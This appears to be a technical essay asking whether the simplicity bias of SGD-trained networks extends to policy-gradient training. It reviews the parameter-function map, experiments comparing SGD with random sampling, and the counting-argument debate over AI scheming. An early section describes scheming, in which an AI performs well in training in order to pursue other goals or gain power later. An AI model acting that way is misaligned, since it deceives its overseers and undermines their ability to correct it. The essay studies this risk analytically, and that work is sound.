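# Does the simplicity bias found in SGD-trained networks extend to policy-gradient training?

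## The claim and the four conditions behind it

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to compute simple functions even when a vast number of complicated ones would fit the training data just as well. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly measures the error on a small batch of examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Large networks have many more weights than examples, so the examples alone don't determine which function the network learns. Yet trained networks mostly give sensible answers on inputs outside the training set. From 2018 onwards, a group at the University of Oxford argued that this is due less to SGD than to how weights encode functions. On their account, simple functions take up so much of the space of weights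 that a random choice among the networks that fit the data would nearly always give a simple one, and SGD does roughly what a random choice would do.

That evidence comes from supervised learning, where a network trains on a fixed set of examples labelled with the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the network instead acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Policy-gradient methods are a large family of methods for doing this, and developers use them both for game-playing agents and for the later training of language models. The network's own behaviour produces the training data, so the data change as the behaviour changes. People outside learning theory care whether simplicity bias persists in this setting, because one side in a dispute about AI safety relies on the supervised evidence.

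### Counting schemers and counting overfitters

The dispute is about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training in order to gain power or pursue other goals later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, laid out the counting argument for expecting it. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins, something that nearly always goes along with gold coins, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal (paperclips, staples, happiness), since any such goal gives it a reason to perform well in training. So there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, and, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict version and doubts its last step, which assumes that SGD is equally likely to produce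 any of the high-scoring models. Carlsmith gives most weight to a less precise version, which holds that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits (gets the training examples right and everything else wrong) can do almost anything on new inputs. There are "more" overfitting networks, so SGD should produce one. They give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all 992 right. The share of these that score even 50 per cent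 on the rest is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. By this count the network should have overfitted, but it generalised. Networks are able to represent the overfitting functions, since researchers have deliberately trained networks to compute them, so the count can't be rescued by ruling those functions out. Belrose and Pope conclude that the mistake is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing is known to favour one over another.

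The parody works less well against someone who counts networks than against someone who counts functions. In the comments under the essay, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argued for a corrected count. One reply there explains that simpler functions are produced by more weight settings, so someone who counts weight settings would predict generalisation. The argument was still going in May 2026, when a forum post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, compared it to Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a "random" chord of a circle is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks the chord by its endpoints, by a point along a radius or by its midpoint. "Random" has no meaning until someone specifies the sampling process. The Oxford group specified one for neural networks, then asked whether SGD resembles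 it.

### From weights to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the parameter-function map $\mathcal{M}$, which takes a setting of the weights, $\theta$, to the function $f_\theta$ that those weights compute. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

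A toy example shows how. Take a network with two weights, $w$ and $b$, that receives an input $x$ of either 0 or 1 and outputs 1 when $wx + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise. It can compute only four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and flip the input. Draw $w$ and $b$ independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The output on input 0 depends on the sign of $b$, and the output on input 1 depends on the sign of $w + b$. These two conditions divide the plane of weights into four wedges, one for each function. The wedges for the two constant functions span 135 degrees each, and those for copy and flip span 45 degrees each. A random draw therefore gives each constant function with probability 3/8 and each of the others with probability 1/8, whereas all four would have probability 1/4 if every function were equally likely.

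The general form of this calculation is the prior over functions,

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta) = f]\; P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta ,$$

where $P_{\text{par}}$ is the distribution of the random weights and the bracket equals 1 if the weights compute $f$ and 0 if they don't. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, built two further quantities on it. One is the Bayesian posterior. Given a training set $S$, discard every random network that makes a mistake on $S$ and look at what remains:

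$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)} ,$$

with $P(S \mid f)$ equal to 1 if $f$ gets all of $S$ right and 0 otherwise, and $P(S)$ the total prior probability of the functions that do. Since $P(S)$ is the same for every function, any bias in the prior passes straight through to the survivors. The other quantity is the optimiser distribution, which records where training actually ends:

$$P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta_f) = f]\; P_{\text{SGD}}(\theta_f \mid \theta_i, S)\; P_{\text{par}}(\theta_i)\, d\theta_i\, d\theta_f .$$

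Each run starts from random weights $\theta_i$ and trains the network with SGD on $S$ until it makes no more mistakes on $S$. The probability of $f$ is the fraction of runs, over many starts, whose final weights $\theta_f$ compute $f$.

In the toy model, let $S$ contain a single example, with input 0 and correct output 0. "Always 0" and "copy" both fit it. Among random draws that fit, they keep their ratio of three to one. SGD gives a different split. Because the only training input is 0, training never changes $w$ and only lowers $b$ until it drops below zero. Half the starts already have $b$ below zero and need no training. In the other half, $b$ stops just below zero, so the sign of $w$ determines which function results, and the two are equally likely.

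| Function | $P(f)$ | $P_B(f \mid S)$ | $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| copy | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| flip | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| always 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |

So SGD favours the simpler function here too, but less strongly than random sampling does. The stopping rule also matters, because if training continued past the first perfect score, $b$ would keep falling and the share of "always 0" would rise towards 1. The definitions don't guarantee that the last two columns agree, so whether they do for real networks is an empirical question.

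### How policy gradient works

In reinforcement learning the network computes a policy, a function from what an agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. Policy-gradient training then repeats a short loop:

1. Feed the current observation $s$ to the network and sample an action $a$ from the probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ that come out.
2. Carry out the action and record the reward $r$.
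3. Compute $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the direction in weight space that would make this same action more likely in this same situation.
4. Move the weights along that direction, by an amount proportional to $r$.
5. Sample again, now from the changed policy.

The logarithm comes from a small piece of calculus. The aim is to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$, the average total reward $R(\tau)$ over the trajectories $\tau$ (whole sequences of observations and actions) that the policy generates. The trouble is that $\theta$ affects which trajectories occur, so one can't simply differentiate the reward. Writing $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory, the identity $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$ turns the derivative back into an average that sampling can estimate:

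$$\nabla_\theta J = \int R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\, d\tau = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] .$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) carries out the remaining step. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own transition probabilities. The logarithm makes the product a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$. What is left is

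$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] ,$$

which for a single action is just $\mathbb{E}[\,r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,]$. An agent can therefore learn this way with no model of how its environment works. The method that estimates this average from sampled trajectories is REINFORCE, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to Williams's work of 1992. PPO and GRPO, the algorithms common in language-model training, are later relatives.

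Supervised training with the usual cross-entropy loss follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the data set's correct answer for input $x$. The policy-gradient update looks almost the same. Suppose the toy network outputs a probability $p = \sigma(wx+b)$ of answering 1, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, instead of a hard 0 or 1. With step size $\eta$, the supervised update changes $b$ by $\eta(y^* - p)$. The policy-gradient update changes it by $\eta\, r\,(a - p)$, which replaces the label with an action $a$ that the network sampled and weights the change by the reward $r$.

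In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed that, for language models, the supervised gradient exactly equals a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for reproducing the reference answer and 0 for anything else, divided by the probability that the model currently gives the reference answer. In the toy, suppose the correct answer has probability 0.01. The supervised update pushes on $b$ with strength 0.99 every time. Policy gradient with a reward of 1 for the correct answer pushes with strength 0.0099 on average, because 99 out of 100 samples are wrong, so they receive no reward and produce no update. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as a special case of policy gradient in which the samples come from a fixed data set and all count as equally good.

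In a footnote, Belrose and Pope use this similarity to extend their case to reinforcement learning. They describe REINFORCE as a kind of generalised imitation, in which the network imitates its better-than-expected trajectories and does the reverse with the worse ones. This is a fair description of one update. But the supervised evidence concerns the result of thousands of updates, and over that many updates the extra factor matters. It differs from input to input and changes as the network learns, so two runs from the same starting weights can take quite different routes. The description also omits that the network itself generates the trajectories it learns from.

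### What the supervised experiments held fixed

The definition of $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$ assumes four conditions: random starting weights, data that does not change, data that does not depend on the learner, and training that ends at a perfect fit. None of the four holds fully in policy-gradient training, and some hold less well than others.

Random starting weights are the condition that policy-gradient training can most easily meet. Mingard and colleagues drew fresh weights from a truncated normal distribution for every run, and someone training a small agent to navigate a maze can do the same. Language models usually don't meet this condition. Wu and colleagues describe a common recipe in which reinforcement learning follows supervised training, so the run starts from weights that already encode a capable model. The prior $P(f)$ of a randomly initialized network is then a poor guide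 to the functions near those starting weights.

A perfect fit is harder to reach in policy-gradient training than in supervised learning. Mingard and colleagues stopped each run after the first full pass with no errors on the training set and discarded the runs that never reached that point. The nearest equivalent for a reward is zero regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the return the policy gets. Outside small artificial tasks, nobody knows the best achievable return. Even where it is known, a network with a softmax output gives every action some probability, so if mistakes reduce the return, its regret can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. In practice, people stop training when the budget runs out or the return levels off, and it may level off while the policy is still mediocre.

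The other two conditions concern the data and are easy to confuse. In supervised learning the data set is fixed. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning the set of examples can vary in size or have no end, because training influences which examples come next, and that in the short run a learner can get stuck by learning from its own behaviour. Here the data both change and depend on the learner, but either can happen, to a greater or lesser degree, without the other.

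Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, separate them with a formula from outside reinforcement learning. Their subject is prediction that alters what it predicts, such as a disease forecast that prompts measures that slow the disease. At time $t$, a model with weights $\theta$ faces data from

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1 - \alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t\, P_t .$$

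$P_t$ is the part of the data that drifts for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the seasons. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the part that responds to the model, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the mix. When $\alpha_t = 1$, the data may change a great deal, but the model has no effect on how they change. When $\alpha_t = 0$, the data change only when the model does.

Suppose we record all the data from one training run, in order, and use it to train a second network with different starting weights. If the data merely changed over time, the recording is an ordered training set, and we can still ask how often training on it ends at a given function. If the data depended on the first network, the second is learning from the results of the first network's actions, whereas its own actions would have produced different data. In policy-gradient training, the data depends on the network at every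 step. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how the policy shapes the data distribution, which settles down only as the policy converges.

How much the training data depends on the policy varies with the task. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes contextual bandits, problems in which an action affects the reward but not which situation comes next, as when a website picks an advertisement for each page view. A language model that answers single questions from a fixed list is in a similar position, because its policy determines the answers but not the questions. In a maze, the policy also determines which squares the agent reaches.

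Dependence on the learner damages the theory more than change does, because it undermines the definition of $P_B(f \mid S)$. Conditioning on $S$ means asking how well every candidate function agrees with the same data. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* when they tried to define a posterior for reinforcement learning. Trajectories generated with weights $w_0$ show how well $w_0$ does, but they don't directly show how well another $w$ would do, so only $w_0$ has a likelihood to put into Bayes' rule. They solve this by reweighting the trajectories. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 and the candidate would take it with probability 0.1, that step counts for a fifth as much in judging the candidate. The unknown workings of the environment cancel out of the ratio, so the weights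 can be calculated without knowing them. The method still requires the old policy to have given some probability to everything the candidate might do, because reweighting can't recover a trajectory that could never have occurred.

### Three claims and a missing comparison

"Neural networks have a simplicity bias" can mean at least three things, and arguments about scheming slide between them.

Simplicity bias can mean that networks with random parameters favour simple functions. This is a claim about $P(f)$, the probability that such a network computes the function $f$, and it involves no training. A function is simple if it has a short description. The theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's outputs. No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers use stand-ins such as the compressed size of the list of outputs.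 Valle Pérez and colleagues start from a bound in information theory, $P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$, where $\tilde{K}$ is one of these stand-ins and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. The bound limits how probable complex functions can be, while simple ones can be common or rare. It doesn't prove that a network's map from parameters to functions is biased, only that any bias must stay within the bound, so experiments are needed to establish the bias.

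It can also mean that SGD finds a function $f$ about as often as random draws that fit the training data $S$ produce it, so that $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S) \approx P_B(f \mid S)$. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume something close to this, and they called the assumption informal. Mingard and colleagues later tested it and found close agreement on small image and text classification tasks.

It can also mean that simple functions are the ones people want, which is a claim about the world. If the true rule in the toy case is "copy", random draws that fit the one training example get it wrong three times in four because of the bias. The Oxford papers treat the simplicity of real-world targets as a reasonable assumption and keep it separate from their other claims. The assumption is much less obvious for an AI system's goals, and both sides of the dispute over scheming have argued that simplicity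 favors their view.

Policy-gradient training bears mainly on the middle claim, that the endpoints of training match random draws. It doesn't change what a policy network's random weights favour before training, or what its designers want from it. The match was established under the four conditions, and the question is whether anything like it holds without them.

A direct test needs a counterpart to $P_{\text{SGD}}$. Fix a task, meaning an environment and a reward, and define the policy-gradient distribution

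$$P_{\text{PG}}(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta_f) = f]\; P_{\text{PG}}(\theta_f \mid \theta_i)\; P_{\text{par}}(\theta_i)\, d\theta_i\, d\theta_f ,$$

the probability that policy-gradient training on that task, from random starting weights, ends at the policy $f$. There is no $S$ in it, because each run makes its own data. Luck also enters in a new place: a few fortunate early actions can change what the network sees from then on. Since a policy consists of probabilities, two runs will almost never agree exactly, and one has to sort policies into groups before counting them, for instance by the likeliest action at each of a list of observations.

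The other half of the comparison is a set of random networks that happen to do the task well. With $G(\theta)$ for the regret of the policy that the weights $\theta$ compute, and $\varepsilon$ for a small tolerance in place of the perfect fit, that is

$$P_B(f \mid G \le \varepsilon) = \frac{\Pr_\theta[\mathcal{M}(\theta) = f \text{ and } G(\theta) \le \varepsilon]}{\Pr_\theta[G(\theta) \le \varepsilon]} .$$

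One would train a small network thousands of times from fresh random weights, keep the runs that end within the tolerance, and compare the frequencies of the resulting policies with these. The task would have to be tiny, or the sampling clever, because very few random networks do well at anything difficult. A close match would mean that the parameter-function map also mostly determines which policies policy-gradient training finds, and the supervised evidence would carry over. A mismatch would show that the training method has an implicit bias of its own, a preference among equally good solutions that the stated objective doesn't contain, but not whether that bias also favours simple policies. Elliott and colleagues use a softer version of the second quantity, which weights networks by their regret instead of applying the cut-off in the formula above. They list its precise relation to the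 endpoints of training as an open problem.

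## Supervised classification: comparing SGD with random sampling

### Random networks with seven binary inputs

The first experiments used a network small enough that randomly drawn weights could produce the same function many times. Valle Pérez and colleagues gave it seven binary inputs, one binary output, and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each (a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero). There are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are $2^{128}$ such strings, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The network can compute almost all of these functions. If random weights produced each one with equal probability, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice.

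In practice some functions came up again and again. Ranked from most to least common, their frequencies closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} ,$$

where $r$ is the rank. This is Zipf's law, which also roughly describes how often words occur in a language. The formula gives the top function a probability of about 1.1 per cent, more than $10^{36}$ times an even share. If it holds all the way down the list, the probabilities span some 39 orders of magnitude, though no feasible sample reaches past the top of the list.

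The researchers measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of each function in a sample of $10^8$ random networks. This measure counts the new patterns that appear when reading along the string. Every high-probability function had low complexity, and the highest probability at each level fell as complexity rose, roughly as the bound $P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$ predicts. Complexity measures based on the shortest logical formula for a function, or on how easily its output flips when an input changes, gave similar results. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

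Favouring each simple function over each complex one is not enough to make a random network simple, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. Treat the bound as an equality, and the probability that a random network computes some function of complexity $K$ is

$$P(K) \approx 2^K \times 2^{-aK+b} = 2^{(1-a)K+b} .$$

With $a = 1$, the two exponentials cancel, so every level of complexity is equally likely. With $a = 0.9$, each level is about 1,000 times as likely as the level 100 units below it. Random networks would then mostly compute complex functions, even though a given simple function would still be $2^{90}$ times as likely as a given function 100 units more complex.

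Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this cancellation matters by weakening the simplicity bias. They used ten-layer tanh networks because the prior of a ReLU network barely changes with the scale of the weights. When the random weights had a standard deviation of 1, the prior looked like that of a ReLU network and $P(K)$ was nearly flat. At a standard deviation of 8, the networks were in a chaotic regime, where each layer amplifies small differences between inputs, and $P(K)$ tilted heavily towards complex functions. Even then, the simplest functions had about $10^{25}$ times the average probability, so a good deal of the bias remained.

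They then trained both kinds of network with a variant of SGD on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the network with the weakened bias did much worse. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the function the strongly biased network learned most often was usually simpler than the target. On very complex targets, both did badly. An unbiased learner, which picks uniformly among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training inputs, does no better than chance. The researchers also tried excluding all functions above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit above the target's complexity hardly affected the strongly biased network but steadily increased the unbiased learner's error.

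This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the prior and generalisation changed with it. When the prior lacked a simplicity bias, SGD did not supply one. A Bayesian calculation also reproduced the main trends in what SGD learned for both kinds of network, using only the prior and the error rates of the most accurate functions at each level of complexity.

The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, without the preprint title's question mark. The abstract describes the same method and main finding, but the bias that was "strong enough to counteract" the growth in the number of complex functions in the preprint now "exactly counteracts" it. The preprint's measurements showed a nearly flat $P(K)$, so "exactly" seems to fit the idealised exponents better than the data.

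Valle Pérez and colleagues had already shown how a biased prior leads to a guarantee about new inputs. Suppose one draws random networks until one of them fits a training set $S$ of $m$ examples. By a theorem from learning theory known as PAC-Bayes, the expected error $\epsilon$ of such a network on new inputs satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln \frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln \frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

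with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples, where $P(S)$ is the chance that a random network fits them all. Take 10,000 examples with two possible labels and $\delta = 0.05$. If every labelling were equally likely, $P(S)$ would be $2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound would come to 50 per cent, which is guessing. If the bias raises $P(S)$ to $2^{-1{,}000}$, the bound drops to about 7 per cent. But the theorem covers random draws, and nobody trains networks that way. Extending it to SGD took the informal assumption that SGD samples the perfectly fitting weights almost evenly.

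### A million training runs on handwritten digits

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues tested that assumption directly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to classify MNIST images of handwritten digits as even or odd. Once the network made no errors on its 10,000 training images, it labelled 100 test images. They treated those 100 labels as the network's function, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, possible functions that fit the training set. They repeated this from a million random starts and counted how often each function came up, which gave them $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$.

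Estimating $P_B(f \mid S)$ took more ingenuity, because no one will ever hit on weights that fit 10,000 images by guessing. The researchers used the fact that when a network with random weights is infinitely wide, its outputs on any list of images follow a joint normal distribution (a Gaussian process), whose covariances one can calculate from the architecture. Write $K_{SS}$ for the covariances among the training outputs, $K_{EE}$ for those among the test outputs, $K_{ES}$ for those between test and training outputs (with $K_{SE}$ its transpose), $y$ for the training labels coded as −1 and 1, and $\sigma^2$ for a noise allowance. Given the training labels, the test outputs then have mean and covariance

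$$\mu = K_{ES}(K_{SS} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \Sigma = K_{EE} - K_{ES}(K_{SS} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} K_{SE} .$$

Each draw from this distribution gives one function, with positive outputs read as 1 and the rest as 0. A million draws gave function frequencies to compare with those from SGD.

The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of SGD's probability and 99.96 per cent of the posterior's. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of each distribution. Their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is little when the average function has a probability of $10^{-30}$. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the random draws. If all $2^{100}$ functions were equally likely, the average error would be 50 per cent. More than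 half of them get between 47 and 53 of the test images wrong, and only about one in $10^{25}$ gets three or fewer wrong.

The match also held, with more scatter, for other architectures, datasets and optimisers. The researchers tested convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They also tested an LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence, on film reviews, and a smaller network on radar readings of the upper atmosphere. Four common variants of SGD (Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop) all gave distributions close to the posterior. Training settings did affect the test error. With Adam, raising the batch size (the number of examples per update) from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, and quadrupling the learning rate then reduced it to 2.14. The Oxford group calls these second-order effects. Their claim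 is about why networks generalise at all, and they leave open how much tuning can improve a network that already does.

Mingard and colleagues offer only heuristic arguments for why SGD tends to find the same functions as random sampling, and say that one should not expect this of an arbitrary learner. One argument is geometric. If some functions occupy regions of weight space many orders of magnitude larger than others, a search from a random start will probably reach a large region first, whatever the details of the search. They compare this to evolution, where the shapes that RNA molecules take in nature are largely those that random genetic sequences produce most often. This can happen before evolution reaches a steady state, because common shapes arise first.

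If that explanation is right, the two methods should agree less when the differences in size are smaller. The researchers tested this by replacing 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones, which forces the network to learn a more complicated function and flattens the posterior. The functions that both methods found still held 99.3 per cent of the posterior's probability, but they accounted for only 24.3 per cent of the optimiser's runs. The other runs ended in functions that were improbable under the posterior. The optimiser's average test error was 13.4 per cent, against 5.80 per cent for the random draws. The agreement therefore depends on a bias strong enough to outweigh everything else that affects training, and is not a general property of gradient descent. Where the bias was too weak, the optimiser's own tendencies made the results worse.

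The main experiment also has more specific limitations. The Gaussian-process calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In that limit, the network also behaves like a linear model, and gradient descent from a random start provably samples from the posterior. Networks with layers 1,024 units wide are therefore among the most likely to show a match. The labels were binary, and two networks counted as the same function if they agreed on 100 images. Doubling the test set would have meant roughly squaring the number of runs. Since errors on different images were nearly independent, and some images were much harder than others, a good part of the agreement is probably due to the same images being hard for both methods. Training stopped at the first perfect score, although 64 further passes through the data with Adagrad gave a very similar match. Because SGD almost never produces a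 function with many errors, the researchers could only conjecture how rare such functions are under SGD.

### Guessing weights until they fit

One can avoid the infinite-width approximation by drawing weights at random and keeping the networks that fit the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), calling the method "guess and check". They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training image correctly. The network was a version of LeNet, a classic image classifier, with over 10,000 weights, and it had to distinguish two classes of image from between 2 and 32 training examples. Larger training sets were impractical because random labelling gets 32 binary labels right only about once in four billion tries. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's and proposed the volume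 hypothesis, that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't.

Networks that make no training errors can still differ in their loss, which also measures how far the right answer outscores the others. Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss for the size of the weights, sorted the networks into bins by loss, and compared SGD with random sampling only within each bin. According to the slides for a talk on the paper, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do much better without the bins, because random sampling mostly finds high-loss solutions. But if SGD reliably finds low-loss solutions and random sampling rarely does, that difference is itself a bias of SGD, and comparing within bins hides it.

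Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem, in the scale of the starting weights. Let $g$ be the margin by which a network scores an image's right class above the wrong one. The loss on that image is $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, and its gradient with respect to the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^g)$, which is 0.27 when $g = 1$ but only 0.00005 when $g = 10$. In the ReLU networks they analyse, multiplying one layer's weights by ten multiplies $g$ by ten without changing any label. Guess and check depends only on the labels, so the scale doesn't affect it. SGD, however, nearly stops once a network with large weights gets the labels right, because the gradients are then tiny.

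Peleg and Hein reproduced the near-tie using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks from each method. Random sampling reached 82.8 per cent test accuracy, and SGD, starting from weights between −1 and 1, reached 83.6 per cent. They then started SGD from the standard Kaiming initialisation, which scales each layer's weights to suit its size. SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent, while random sampling's did not change. When they used SGD to train the randomly sampled networks further, nearly all improved, although every one already fitted the training data perfectly. Evidently there are many weight settings that generalise very well and that SGD can find, but they are a small fraction of all those that fit the training data.

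This sensitivity to scale also complicates the tanh experiment. Starting with larger weights weakened the bias of the prior, but it may also have changed SGD's training dynamics, so the weaker bias may not explain all of the loss of generalisation.

Peleg and Hein next varied network size, using three architectures and up to 32 training images. Widening the layers improved SGD but had little effect on random sampling, so the benefit of width must come from SGD. In wider networks, SGD found solutions with larger margins. Adding layers made random sampling worse, and either worsened SGD or left it about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture because it appears even without gradient descent.

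These patterns may not be general. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a deep network in which the product of several matrices has to reproduce a partly known matrix. They proved that random sampling, which they call guess and check, generalises worse in this model as width increases and better as depth increases. Peleg and Hein, by contrast, found that random sampling generalised worse with depth and that width neither helped nor hurt.

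The two kinds of random sampling also differ in what counts as fitting the training data. In guess and check, a network only has to classify the training examples correctly, however narrowly. The Gaussian-process calculation behind the 913 functions requires training outputs near −1 or 1, which excludes most of the narrow successes. SGD with a squared-error loss trains toward the same targets, which probably explains some of the closer match. It can't explain all of it, because Mingard and colleagues still found a strong correlation when they conditioned the posterior on correct labels alone, using a cruder approximation.

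### How the comparison changes with more data

The amount of data also differs, with 10,000 images in one case and 16 in the other. Mingard and colleagues had found that the match became closer as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested intermediate training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, using all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

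Plain guessing can't reach 600 images, so they borrowed a method from statistical physics, the Wang-Landau algorithm, and used networks whose 76,000 to 152,000 weights were all either −1 or 1. The algorithm estimates $g(A, Q)$, the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min(1,\, g(A,Q)/g(A',Q'))$, using the current estimates, so that the walk favours rare combinations of accuracies.
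3. Raise the estimate for wherever the walk now stands, which makes the next visit there less likely.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, make the adjustments smaller and carry on.

The longest run took 645 hours. At the end of a run, the peak of $g$ among settings with no training errors gives the test accuracy of a typical random network that fits the training data. The table shows how many percentage points higher SGD's test accuracy is than that network's.

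| Data set and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Between 30 and 300 images, SGD's lead shrank in every case. Between 300 and 600, it shrank in three cases and grew slightly in the other three, by amounts well within the variation between SGD runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's advantage generally diminishes with more data, which reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with recent simulations by Yang and colleagues, who found that typical random solutions match or beat SGD on larger data sets. The downward trend is convincing, but SGD was still 7 to 12 points ahead at 600 images, and the table doesn't show how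 fast the rest of the gap closes. Binary weights also need a special training method, so the SGD used here isn't quite the usual algorithm.

Two studies of trained networks fit the same account. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volume around solutions as the training set grew. With little data, solutions that generalise well exist but are small and hard to hit. More data changes the landscape so that they become large relative to the rest. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated that networks which they had deliberately made to overfit occupy smaller volumes than networks that generalise. They call this broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but not enough to confirm any specific version of it. (Belrose also co-wrote the essay that mocked the counting argument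 for scheming.)

For classification with plenty of clean data, the parameter-function map still looks like the main influence on which function SGD finds. But SGD and random sampling are not interchangeable. SGD is much better with few examples, and it was worse with noisy labels. The studies also compared different things. Mingard and colleagues matched individual functions, while the later studies mostly compared average test accuracy, which can be the same for two methods that make different mistakes.

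Belrose and Pope's parody requires only that counting functions be a bad guide to training, so it doesn't depend on SGD matching random sampling. Random sampling is enough to show that the guide is bad, since it reaches 82.8 per cent accuracy from 16 images, where chance would give 50. The reply that one should count weight settings instead of functions depends more on the match, because it uses the volume of weight space to predict what SGD will do. For the digits 0 and 7, that prediction would have been off by more than 13 percentage points. A policy-gradient learner that has found only a few rewarded actions may be closer to that case than to the one with 10,000 correct labels.

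### When a preference for simple functions helps

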